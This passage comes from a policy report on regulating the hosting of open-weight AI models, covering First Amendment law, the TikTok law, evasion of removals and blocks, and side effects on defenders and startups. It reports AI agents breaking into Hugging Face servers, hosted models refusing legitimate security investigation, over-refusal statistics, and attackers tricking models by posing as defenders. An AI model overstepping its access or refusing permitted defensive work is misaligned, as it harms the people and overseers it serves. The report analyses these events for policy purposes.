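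Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, similarly conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that people write to train and run a model, but not the weights. They compare weights to object code and say that the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection in Bernstein's case. But as Rozenshtein notes, the court did not decide whether object code is protected. The comparison is reasonable, but the precedent doesn't settle whether weights are protected.

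Opponents of restriction focus more on a model's output. TechFreedom's *AI + 1A* (2026) relies on Americans' right to receive information from any source and on AI companies' right to make editorial choices about training and guardrails. A contributor to Lawfare argues that laws on language models regulate "pure speech" and should face the strictest test courts apply. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) more cautiously told NTIA that the First Amendment may require the government to tailor its policies on open models. Courts have not adopted the broader view. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

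The right to receive information matters most when the model is Chinese. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot AI has none in Beijing. But in Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Court ruled that the government could not require Americans to request foreign propaganda before the post office would deliver it. An American who wants to use Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, or an American hub that wants to carry it, could bring a First Amendment challenge even if Moonshot couldn't.

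Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on distributing weights might violate the rights of people who need them to use a model, as a ban on selling a video game would. He thinks this seldom matters because most people use models in the cloud. That argument is a good defense of a rule against publishing weights but a weaker defense of a hosting ban, which would also stop people from using the model in American clouds. A court could therefore decide that weights aren't speech and still find that a hosting ban burdens speech.

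### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that any scheme to license them should carry First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible because an agency that wrongly assumed weights were not speech could lose its whole scheme in court. The question was still unsettled in early December 2026. No reported ruling had decided it, and no federal statute ordered hosts to drop a model.

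Mark and Scher draw four requirements for such protections from Supreme Court cases about film censors, parade permits and sex shops. The last column below applies each requirement to an agency that licenses weights.

| Safeguard | Case | What the agency would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham (1969): officials could refuse a parade for reasons as vague as "public welfare" | Publish the tests and the results that lead to refusal |
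| Prompt decision | FW/PBS v. Dallas (1990): the city set no effective deadline for licensing sexually oriented businesses | Set a short deadline and hire enough staff to test models within it |
| Access to a court | Freedman v. Maryland (1965): a film-maker could wait months for a judge to review the censors' decision | Give written reasons and a record that a judge can review quickly |
| Burden on the government | Freedman again: the censor must prove that it may ban the film | Show that the model is dangerous, instead of making the developer show that it is safe |

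The first safeguard conflicts with current American practice. Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified test of hacking ability, and Commerce published no criteria before its letter to Anthropic. To meet the safeguard, an agency could keep the test questions secret but would have to publish what kind of ability it measures and what level leads to refusal.

Export law makes the third safeguard difficult too. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the statute that normally governs how courts review agency decisions. A developer can still bring a constitutional claim, but it can't sue just because Commerce weighed the evidence badly. Congress would probably have to create a right to sue that provides faster and fuller review.

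The fourth safeguard creates a problem for Mark and Scher's proposal. They favour approval modelled on drug regulation, in which a company must demonstrate safety before it sells a product, but Freedman puts the burden of proof on the censor. One compromise would be for the developer to hand over its test results and the agency to use them to prove the model is dangerous. In the Dallas case, three justices thought the government didn't need to carry this burden when it licensed businesses rather than judging individual works. An agency that reviews models one by one looks more like the film censor, so that exception may not cover it.

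The Court requires fewer procedural protections for rules that don't depend on content. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), it let a city require permits for large gatherings in its parks without all the protections in Freedman, as long as officials had adequate standards and courts could review their decisions. A rule requiring every hub to check files for malware might count as content-neutral. A rule against models that produce instructions for making a virus depends on the content of their output, so a court might treat it as content-based and apply strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

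Mark and Scher think the government could meet that test for biological weapons. They cite Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Court let Congress forbid expert training for listed terrorist groups without proof of an imminent attack. But that law covered help coordinated with a particular group, and a developer that posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with anyone.

A flat ban on hosting a named model is harder to defend than a licence. If weights are speech, the ban resembles an order not to publish, which courts allow only to prevent direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 a federal judge did stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published much the same information. K3.1 Pro's weights had spread around the world before anyone could have asked a judge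 to block their release.

### The TikTok law

After the courts blocked the 2020 orders, Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which the Berman Amendment doesn't limit. The Act became law on 24 April 2024 and gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. After that date, it barred app stores from distributing, maintaining or updating the app for users in the United States, and barred companies from providing internet hosting that enabled others to do so. The Act's definition of hosting includes file and cloud hosting. The Act did not make it an offence to use the app.

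The penalty was up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app because of the violation. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the maximum exposure was

170,000,000 × $5,000 = $850 billion.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, in TikTok v. Garland, with no dissents. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. It found that the law was aimed at a foreign adversary's control of the platform rather than at what people said on it. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

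The government argued that China could collect data on Americans and secretly manipulate what they saw. The Court relied on the data argument. It accepted that China could use the data to track federal employees or build files for blackmail, and that a sale would address the problem without closing the platform. It stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its holding and wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted that the law was content-neutral. He was glad that the Court had not endorsed the manipulation argument.

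TikTok shut down for American users late on 18 January and came back around midday on the 19th, after Trump, who took office the next day, promised not to punish its service providers. On 20 January he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he extended the delay several times. Apple and Google did not restore the app to their stores until 13 February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi had assured companies in writing that they faced no liability. A joint venture with American and other investors took over the American business in January 2026, and ByteDance kept just under 20%.

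### From an app to a file

The current law can't be used against K3.1 Pro. Apart from ByteDance's products, it covers only companies that operate a website or app with more than a million monthly users, where people create accounts and share content with each other. Congress would have to pass a new statute, and only parts of the current one would suit a downloadable file.

| Part of the TikTok law | Effect on TikTok | Effect on published weights |
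|---|---|---|
| Duty on app stores and hosts | Both could identify the app | Hubs and model catalogues could comply; firms that rent out machines mostly can't see the model |
| Ban on maintenance and updates | The app stops working without its servers | Existing copies keep working |
| Foreign control | ByteDance ran the service and could change it | Moonshot AI can't change or watch a copy on someone else's server |
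| Sale as a way out | A new owner could keep the service open | A sale would leave the weights exactly as they were |
| Penalty for each user | Tied to a known user base | A hub could count downloads, but not later copies |

The TikTok law's duty on hosts is the part that would work best for published weights. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their US app stores for almost four weeks, although the president had said he wouldn't enforce the law, so American hubs and large clouds would almost certainly drop a named model under a similar penalty. If a hub let 20,000 Americans download the model, a penalty of $5,000 each would total $100 million, far more than most hubs could earn from one free file.

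The Court's reasoning applies much less well to published weights. Its main concern was personal data flowing to a company that China could control, and a copy of K3.1 Pro on an American server need not send anything to China. That concern does apply to Moonshot's own app and API, so Congress could more easily defend restricting those. To justify a ban on hosting the weights, the government would have to rely on hidden flaws or dangerous abilities in the model. If it argued that the model spreads Chinese propaganda, it would be making the manipulation argument that the Court declined to endorse.

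The lack of a way to end the ban would also weaken the government's case under intermediate scrutiny. ByteDance could keep the American service open by selling it, which made the TikTok law easier to defend as no broader than necessary. The closest equivalent for weights would be MacCarthy's proposal to let a model back onto American hosts if it passes a safety test. But the owner of a model that fails can't fix every copy at once, and if an American company corrected its own copy, it would be unclear whether that was still the banned model. The TikTok law avoided this question because it depended on who operated the app, and nobody in China operates an American company's fine-tuned copy.

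Congress passed the law with large majorities and the Supreme Court upheld it, yet the president suspended enforcement for a year through executive orders and letters. Hosts that relied on the letters took some risk, since the government generally has five years to seek civil penalties and a later administration might not accept that Bondi could give up the government's claims. A host ordered to drop a Chinese model would face the same uncertainty about enforcement, especially while the US and China are negotiating over AI.

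## What users do when a model is withdrawn or blocked

TikTok went offline in January 2025 because the app can't work without ByteDance's servers. Users of open-weight models have more options. If one source closes, they can download another copy, run the model on their own machine, buy access through a reseller, or switch to a different model. Researchers have partly measured each of these responses, but seldom for models as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best evidence on what happens after a removal comes from small image models.

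### The models that Civitai deleted

Civitai is a model hub for image generators. Many of its files are LoRA adapters, small add-ons that teach a general image model a particular face, character or style. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that 80% of the hub's "Celebrity" models were LoRA adapters and that the deepfake models overwhelmingly targeted women. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), a University of Zurich survey, found that 33,804 of 221,304 Civitai files, about 15%, imitated real people.

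In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that payment companies had pressured Civitai, and that the site also cited new rules in the United States and Europe. The Oxford Internet Institute said that all 35,000 deepfake models in its study would disappear from the site.

Users started saving the files before the deadline. Nobody can count the copies on private drives, but 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported on copies that were uploaded elsewhere. By July, Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and volunteers who organised on Discord had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. That is about one in ten, and the true share was probably higher, because the reporter could find only the copies listed in the volunteers' index.

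The volunteers gave the files names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find them. Users had to use the index, which could match a deleted model to its new copy by its SHA-256 hash, which suggests that many of the copies were exact. The Zurich researchers already had the hashes of the deleted models, and Hugging Face could have used those hashes to find many of the copies.

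The volunteers had moved the files to Hugging Face, which had looser rules. Its content policy did not explicitly forbid models of real people. The company later removed some of the tools that journalists had reported. But in 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that many others were still there, and that most of the users it had identified a year earlier still seemed to have accounts. A legal ban that covered both hubs would have left the volunteers without their main storage site.

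### What the archives held a year later

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight hubs with 99 keywords taken from the hubs' own policies. By 31 May 2026 it had found 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that at least one hub prohibits or restricts. This broad definition mostly captures models that make sexual images, which are often legal. Of the total, 38% copy protected characters and only 935 models imitate real people.

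About a third of the models, 8,318, were listed on an archive site that links to files on other hubs and publishes no content rules. Civitai had removed 997 of these, or 12%, but users could still download them. The study doesn't give the number of removed models that disappeared altogether, so it doesn't show what share of all removed models remained available.

Of the models in the study that date from April 2025, 62% were on the archive, and most of those arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules. So many uploads in one day look more like bulk copying by a few people than thousands of developers deciding to move, though Wang and colleagues call this a migration. New uploads of such models to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the ban on depicting real people, which came only in May and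 covered a small part of what the researchers counted.

A small group also did much of the copying. The archive's links led to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, which 424 accounts had uploaded. Four-fifths of their repositories had no description or an empty one, which makes it harder for other users to recognise and report the contents. But if Hugging Face wanted to act, it would have to deal with only a few hundred accounts, a manageable number.

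Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied what people who want such images use. They collected 3,661 threads posted on 4chan over 41 days, from late January to early March 2026, and found working links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual. One archive site supplied 98.7% of them. Of the models shared through that site, 63% had been deleted from their original hub at least once.

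This is far above the 12% in the other study, probably because the two samples differ. Most of the sexual models shared on 4chan imitated particular people, and hubs now delete such models, whereas Wang and colleagues counted a great deal of material that Civitai still allows. Cui and colleagues' sample also includes only people who kept looking after the ban, not those who gave up.

Text models with their safeguards removed follow a similar pattern. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that other users had repackaged each model 2.4 times on average, and that three accounts had made 52% of the copies.

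All these files are much easier to hide than the largest language models. About 95% of the models in the eight-hub study were LoRA adapters, which are small enough that one folder can hold thousands of them. K3.1 Pro takes up more than a terabyte. Few volunteers could store and share it for free, and a hub would notice a file that large even if it were renamed. If American hubs removed K3.1 Pro, it would therefore probably be harder to find than a celebrity adapter, although Chinese hubs could keep offering it.

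### How many people run their own servers

The closest thing to a census of self-hosting covers Ollama, a popular free program for running language models. Some owners accidentally leave their Ollama servers open to the internet, so anyone can see which models they hold. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for such servers from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, every day except three lost to failures.

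| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Open servers on the first day | 10,473 |
| Highest daily count (25 April 2025) | 16,821 |
| Open servers on the last day | 16,059 |
| Different internet addresses over the year | 152,137 |
| Addresses seen on one day only | 26.4% |
| Addresses seen on 90 days or more | 10.3% |

The yearly total of 152,137 addresses is more than nine times the last day's count because many addresses were online only briefly. Half of all the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. One server can use several addresses over a year, so the total is not a count of servers or people. Xu and colleagues also cite an industry figure of more than 175,000. That figure is much closer to their yearly total than to any daily count, so it may include servers that were not online at the same time.

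The scans miss most private use. A laptop on a home network or a properly protected company server would not respond to a scan, and the study did not cover other programs that do the same job. It also does not show why people ran their own models. Nobody had banned these models, and convenience or privacy would explain most of the servers.

The servers' locations are more useful for judging an American ban. China accounted for 29% of the daily observations and the United States for 22%. Ten cloud companies hosted 47%. The four American ones (Akamai, Oracle, DigitalOcean and Amazon) hosted about 15%, the three Chinese ones 17% and the three European ones 15%. If Washington ordered American clouds to stop these servers from running a particular model, the order would not reach most of the servers.

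The models on these servers are also mostly small. The most common one, SmolLM2, has 135 million parameters and takes up 271 MB, so its users could move it to almost any computer. The scans are therefore weak evidence about K3.1 Pro, and nobody has published a comparable count for it.

Owners of these servers rarely change their software, either. Xu and colleagues looked at servers whose version of Ollama lacked one of five security fixes, and found that at most 2.9% had upgraded at the same address by the end of the study. If so few owners install a fix that protects their own servers, a developer can't expect many to delete a model because it has been withdrawn.

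### Blocked models at a discount

Developers have much more control over a closed model, but customers don't always stop using it when they lose access. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. Since September 2025 it has also refused companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate, and in April 2026 it began asking some users for identity documents.

In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian (2026) reports that Chinese developers get around the block on Claude by buying from resellers. Resellers usually charge one yuan for tokens that officially cost a dollar. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of about 86%, within the 70–90% range Qian gives. The buyers include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists.

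There is no reliable figure for the size of this market. Anthropic reported in February that a single network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, and a White House memo in April referred to "tens of thousands". Both figures concern efforts to distil American models, so they don't show how many ordinary customers the resellers have. Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in April, which may partly reflect Chinese users, but many international companies also have offices there.

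People in China whom Anthropic blocks from using Claude can buy access from resellers for less than permitted customers pay, although bans normally raise prices. Many don't get the model they paid for. Researchers at the German security institute CISPA tested 17 resellers of AI models and found that they often substituted a different model. One product sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, against 84% for the real model. Resellers can also read everything their customers send. Anthropic's block has therefore lowered the quality and privacy of Claude for many people in China without ending its use. Large companies with trade secrets have good reason to avoid these resellers.

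### Chinese models through American intermediaries

In the United States, by contrast, Chinese models are legal, and American companies sell access to them. The best data on this trade comes from the marketplace OpenRouter, which studied 100 trillion tokens with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reported that Chinese open models grew from 1.2% of those tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% within a few months of 2025. The headline overstates the result, because the study measured only traffic through OpenRouter, which most people who use ChatGPT or Gemini don't use.

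Much of the growth is due to price. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Chinese open models cost 60–90% less on OpenRouter than the leading American products. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends in), while GPT-5.5 cost $5.00. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that companies were moving to cheaper Chinese models even before Kimi K3 appeared.

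OpenRouter's customers are the easiest for a hosting ban to reach. They have no weights or servers of their own, so if OpenRouter and the companies that run models for it dropped a model, their programs would stop working until they chose another. Most would probably switch quickly. Meta's Llama models led the open-weight market in 2023 and 2024 but handled less than 1% of OpenRouter's traffic by August 2026, so its customers are used to changing models.

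Some users would switch to a foreign provider. An American ban on hosting K3.1 Pro would not by itself shut down Moonshot's own API or a European provider's. Unless the government also barred Americans from using those services, a small developer could keep using the model by changing the address their program sends requests to.

### Whether obstacles reduce use

People can usually find a copy of a removed model if they keep looking, but many may give up. None of the studies above measured how many images people made with Civitai's models before and after the ban, so the evidence that making models harder to find reduces their use is indirect.

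*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that obstacles reduce harm even when they don't stop everyone. It compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 behind its own service, filtered sexual images out of the training data and blocked prompts that named celebrities. Users still got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make such images of particular people. A few months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could switch off, and versions of the model became standard tools for this abuse.

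The two models differed in more than their hosting, including their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access. It also involves a model that its developer never published, and withholding weights restricts access much more than removing them from a hub after release.

Cost seems to matter too. On 4chan, videos made up 34% of the sexual AI content and images 66%, although one current video model can easily make short clips from a single photograph. Cui and colleagues attribute the gap partly to resources. Making a video through an API costs about 17 times as much as making an image, and a common video model needs a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, against 8 GB for a common image model. For text models, 10a Labs found that use was more closely related to how easily developers could install a model than to how many models were available.

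Research on film piracy shows why the number of hosts matters. Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and colleagues studied British court orders that made internet providers block pirate sites. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, users largely moved to other pirate sites. When they blocked 53 sites in 2014, piracy fell overall and people used legal streaming services more.

Civitai's ban resembles the first of these blocks because users could move the files straight to Hugging Face. A government order covering every large American model hub and cloud provider would be closer to the second. The comparison works best for users with a good legal alternative. A company that loses K3.1 Pro can buy another general-purpose model, much as a film fan can pay for a streaming service, but someone who wants fake sexual images of a classmate has no lawful substitute.

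### The cost of doing without a host

A company that can no longer buy a model from a host may rent a server and run it there. This saves money only above a certain volume:

break-even tokens per month = server cost per month ÷ price per token.

Suppose the company rents sixteen H200 chips, the number a Hugging Face user used to run Kimi K3. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the server costs 16 × $3 × 730 hours, or $35,040 a month. If it processes 10,000 tokens a second, counting input and output together, it could handle about 26 billion tokens a month running nonstop. Both the hourly price and the processing speed are assumed, not measured. The table compares this server with three services at the prices Fortune reported, using the input price for every token.

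| Service that the server replaces | Price per million tokens | Break-even volume per month | Can the server produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | 250 billion | No, it would need to be almost ten times as fast |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | About $0.42 | 83 billion | No, it would need to be three times as fast |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | 7 billion | Yes, at 27% of its capacity |

Even at full capacity, the rented server costs $1.33 per million tokens. Hosts can charge less because they run many servers, fill them with requests from thousands of customers and buy chips cheaply. Few companies would therefore rent a server while a cheap host remained available.

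If a ban made American hosts drop Chinese models, a company would compare the cost of running its own server with the price of the models it could still buy. If those cost $5.00 per million tokens, the server would pay for itself at 7 billion tokens a month, even at half the assumed speed. Hosts also generally charge more for output than for input, which would lower the threshold further. Below the threshold, a company would save money by paying for a permitted model, even before counting the staff needed to run a server. A hosting ban that allowed self-hosting would therefore lead small users to give up Chinese models first. A good, low-priced American open-weight model would remove large users' incentive to self-host Chinese ones as well.

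Running a small model on one's own computer also costs more per token than using a host, but the total is small enough that the difference hardly matters. A $1,500 computer that lasts three years costs about $42 a month. To match a host's price of $0.14 per million tokens, it would have to produce 298 million tokens a month, but at an assumed 30 tokens a second it could produce at most 79 million. Electricity alone, at 100 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, would cost about 19 cents per million tokens, which is more than DeepSeek charges for a far larger model.

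People run small models at home for reasons such as privacy, or because no host would accept what they want to do. Someone who already owns the computer and needs a million tokens a month pays 19 cents and waits about nine hours in total, and a hosting ban could not make that expensive.

### Who would be bound by a hosting ban

**Casual users** would mostly lose access to the largest models, because they reach these models through an app or a marketplace and few would rent sixteen chips to keep using one. They could still use a foreign service if the law let them, or run a small model on a laptop. Where a banned file is small and easy to copy, as with Civitai's adapters, the people who lose it are those who search the main site and look no further.

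**Companies with compliance departments** would obey a ban, so its wording matters most for them. If it covered only hosts, a large company could lawfully download K3.1 Pro and run it on its own servers, and the cost example suggests that some would. If it also covered use, they would stop. They would then be exposed only through suppliers that built a Chinese model into a product without disclosing it, as Cursor did.

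Determined criminals would be little affected, because they could rent a server and run the model themselves. At the assumed price, the sixteen-chip server costs $48 an hour, so a group that needed K3.1 Pro for twenty hours would pay $960. The provider would probably not know which model was running. Customer checks might deter some criminals, but others would rent from a provider in a country that doesn't require them.

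The line between criminals and casual users is not always clear, because skilled offenders supply unskilled ones. On 4chan, people who couldn't make fake sexual images posted photographs and asked others to do it. A small group of producers was the most active in answering these requests, and the busiest made 780 items in 41 days. Even if a ban stopped every casual user from running a model, they could still ask someone else to make the images.

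**States** would not be bound at all. A government can keep a copy of any published weights and run it on its own machines, and China has its own hubs and clouds. The limit on a state is the number of chips it can get, and November's rule on rented computing only partly restricts Chinese companies' access to them.

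## Side effects on defenders, smaller firms and other countries

Access restrictions mostly constrain people who follow the rules, so those people bear most of the side effects. Critics have warned of harm to security teams, startups, customers of withdrawn models, poorer countries and outside researchers. The evidence ranges from one well-documented incident to forecasts by people with money at stake.

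### Security teams that models refuse to help

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of the model hub Hugging Face. To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face's security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which included real attack commands and malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent this material to leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own infrastructure. The team finished in hours what usually takes days, and neither the attackers' data nor the credentials in it left the company.

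Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused "a large part of that work", so they evidently did some of it. The June order does not explain Opus's refusals, because it never covered Opus. It may have contributed to Fable's, since the classifier that Anthropic trained before Fable's return also interrupts more ordinary coding.

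The incident is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can block defenders, and that a team with its own copy of a capable model can avoid the problem. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a hosting ban, which would depend on the wording. Hugging Face distributes GLM-5.2, so a ban on hubs would have stopped it from offering the model, though perhaps not from keeping a private copy. A ban on clouds would have mattered only if the company's "own infrastructure" included rented machines. It may have, since the attackers stole cloud credentials. Hugging Face also did not report trying an American open-weight model, which might have worked too.

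People drew stronger conclusions from the incident than the disclosure supports. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, said that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. In its disclosure, however, the company called the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders, before an incident, to choose and test a model they can run themselves.

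Refusals like these had already affected other defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that students made to AI models during a US contest in which they defended live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for hardening systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

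These models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the pattern fits what happened at Hugging Face. Campbell and colleagues found that a request's similarity in meaning to harmful requests predicted refusals much better than particular keywords did. None of the students' log-analysis requests was refused, presumably because few of them contained attack code, whereas Hugging Face's logs did.

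Even a low refusal rate matters when software works in many steps. If each request had an independent 12.2% chance of refusal, a ten-step analysis would finish without a refusal only 27% of the time (0.878^10). At the refusal rate for malware, it would do so 1.5% of the time. The independence assumption is rough. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an automated defender may stop.

Developers have reason to be cautious about claims of defensive work, because a model that accepted all of them would also help attackers. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* notes that in recent breaches attackers tricked models by presenting the work as defensive.

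### What startups would pay

The startups' claim that a ban would raise their costs rests mainly on the founders' survey in the Little Tech Association's July letter. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA': startups pressionam Trump contra restrições sobre modelos da China* (2026) reports that nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models, mostly with American hosts or on their own hardware. The Atlantic Council article says more loosely that they used such models in their products, which would include a company that uses an open model for one minor feature and would lose little from a ban.

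Nobody has independently verified the survey, and payment records show a very different pattern across American business as a whole. Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) used data from Ramp, a corporate card company, to count firms that pay for platforms offering many models, including Chinese ones. In June, 5.8% of firms that spent money on AI paid for such a platform, up from 4.5% in January. Of these, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. About 0.2% of AI-spending firms (5.8% × 3.6%) therefore paid for a platform without also paying either company.

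The payment data are also imperfect, because they miss companies that download free weights and run them on their own machines, and they include platform customers that use only American models. But they suggest that the cost of a ban would fall on a small group of heavy users. The median firm on these platforms spent $248 per employee on AI in June, compared with $10.59 for the median AI-spending firm.

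How much a heavy user would lose depends on how far it relies on the banned models:

increase in AI bill = s × (k − 1),

where s is the share of the firm's AI spending that goes to banned models and k is how many times as much the replacement costs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the best open model with the leading closed one, which scores three points higher on a general index, and puts the open model's price at 60% of the closed one's. That makes k about 1.67. Another comparison in the same work, with Anthropic's Fable 5, puts an open model at 30% of the price, so k is about 3.33.

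| Share of AI spending on banned models | Bill rises by, if k = 1.67 | Bill rises by, if k = 3.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% | 117% |
| 100% | 67% | 233% |

These figures assume that the firm switches to an expensive closed model and uses it as much as it used the old one. An American open-weight model such as Muse Spark Open would probably cost less, though the firm would still have to test the replacement and adapt its software.

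Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI infrastructure startup Particle, said a ban would cause "hundreds of companies to shut down immediately", according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*. For that to happen, hundreds of firms would need to have no time to switch and too little money to absorb the cost. The available data don't show that many such firms, and Doshi's company belongs to the association that sent the letter.

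#### Clouds as gatekeepers

A hosting rule could also reduce competition among hosts, because checking customers and models has a fixed cost. If it costs $500,000 a year, it takes 10% of revenue from a host with $5 million in revenue and 0.1% from one with $500 million. Small hosts would raise their prices or leave the market, and the largest clouds would have more say over which models businesses can buy. Some of those clouds also sell rival models. Google has Gemini, and Amazon invests in Anthropic.

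No hosting ban has been in force long enough to show whether it would lock in the largest companies. The large clouds earn money from open models too, and Google and Microsoft signed the July letter against prohibition. A stronger reason to expect lock-in is that a rule written around the largest companies' existing procedures would be cheapest for those companies to follow. Newcomer's *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI* reports that many people similarly think the global regulator OpenAI and Anthropic favour could entrench the two companies.

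### Eighteen days without Fable

The government's June order cut companies off from Fable 5, a hosted model, without notice. According to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cites this as an argument for open models, because nobody can switch off a model that runs on its user's own machine.

The 18-day outage was very long for business software. A guarantee of 99.9% availability allows just under nine hours of downtime a year, so 18 days would use up 49 years' allowance. But the damage was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few companies can have rebuilt their products around it, although Legion LegalTech said it had. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so customers could return to older Claude models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing partners may have lost more, because they went without Mythos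 5 for two weeks or longer.

There is little sign that businesses changed suppliers as a result. In Ramp's data for June, the share of businesses that paid Anthropic rose 1.4 percentage points to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share slipped 0.1 points to 39.5%. This measure counts whether a firm paid at all, so it would miss one that kept a small Claude subscription and moved most of its work elsewhere. In June, Newcomer's *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI* described renewed interest in open models among investors and companies because of rising bills and the dispute over Mythos. That is evidence of interest rather than switching, and rising bills would have produced some of it without the dispute.

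Many developers could have switched quickly. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 50% of developers who were adding AI features to their applications used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. The last group would have had the most trouble because they weren't already using an open model. But using an open model doesn't guarantee uninterrupted access. A firm that buys Kimi K3 from an American host could lose it overnight under a hosting ban, just as Fable's customers lost Fable. Unlike them, it could look for another host, or run the weights itself if it has the hardware.

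### Countries that rent their computing

Gomes argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative would push people to use AI through informal channels, make countries more dependent on foreign clouds, and drive customers to providers outside Western regulation. Countries with little computing power would suffer most. Gomes cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) that found public cloud regions (sites where cloud companies rent out machines) in only 39 countries. Only 30 of those countries had regions with GPUs, which leaves more than 160 countries without one. China and the United States had 49 of the GPU regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

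A health ministry in a country with no AI chips to rent can run a small open model on ordinary servers or send its data to a foreign provider. If American hubs had to remove Chinese models, the ministry would have fewer places to download small ones. If American clouds had to drop them, it would lose a source of the largest ones, which it can't run itself. It would then have to use a Chinese cloud, pay for an American closed model or accept a less capable model. A German ministry could rent chips in Germany to run the largest models.

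One objection is that computing is becoming cheap enough to close the gap. Running a model of GPT-3.5's quality cost 280 times less in October 2024 than in November 2022. Gomes replies that cheap inference doesn't give a country the ability to train models, and that buying it from abroad means sending data abroad. This is a fair point about dependence, but it weakens the claim that a hosting ban would leave poor countries without useful AI.

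The evidence that restriction pushes people into unsupervised settings is mixed. Gomes points to chip smuggling and to a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Neither shows what people do after a government restricts a model, because the smuggling involves hardware and the survey covers companies' own rules. The volunteers who re-uploaded Civitai's deleted models and the Chinese developers who buy Claude through resellers are closer examples.

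Displacement isn't always harmful. Mozilla found that at least eight jurisdictions have restricted hosted AI services, and that companies responded by banning the service while running the weights on their own machines. This was a good outcome for any government worried about a foreign company collecting its citizens' data, but it made the job harder for any government trying to stop criminals from using the model. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and argues only that displacement may offset the gain.

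#### Will foreign customers turn to Chinese suppliers?

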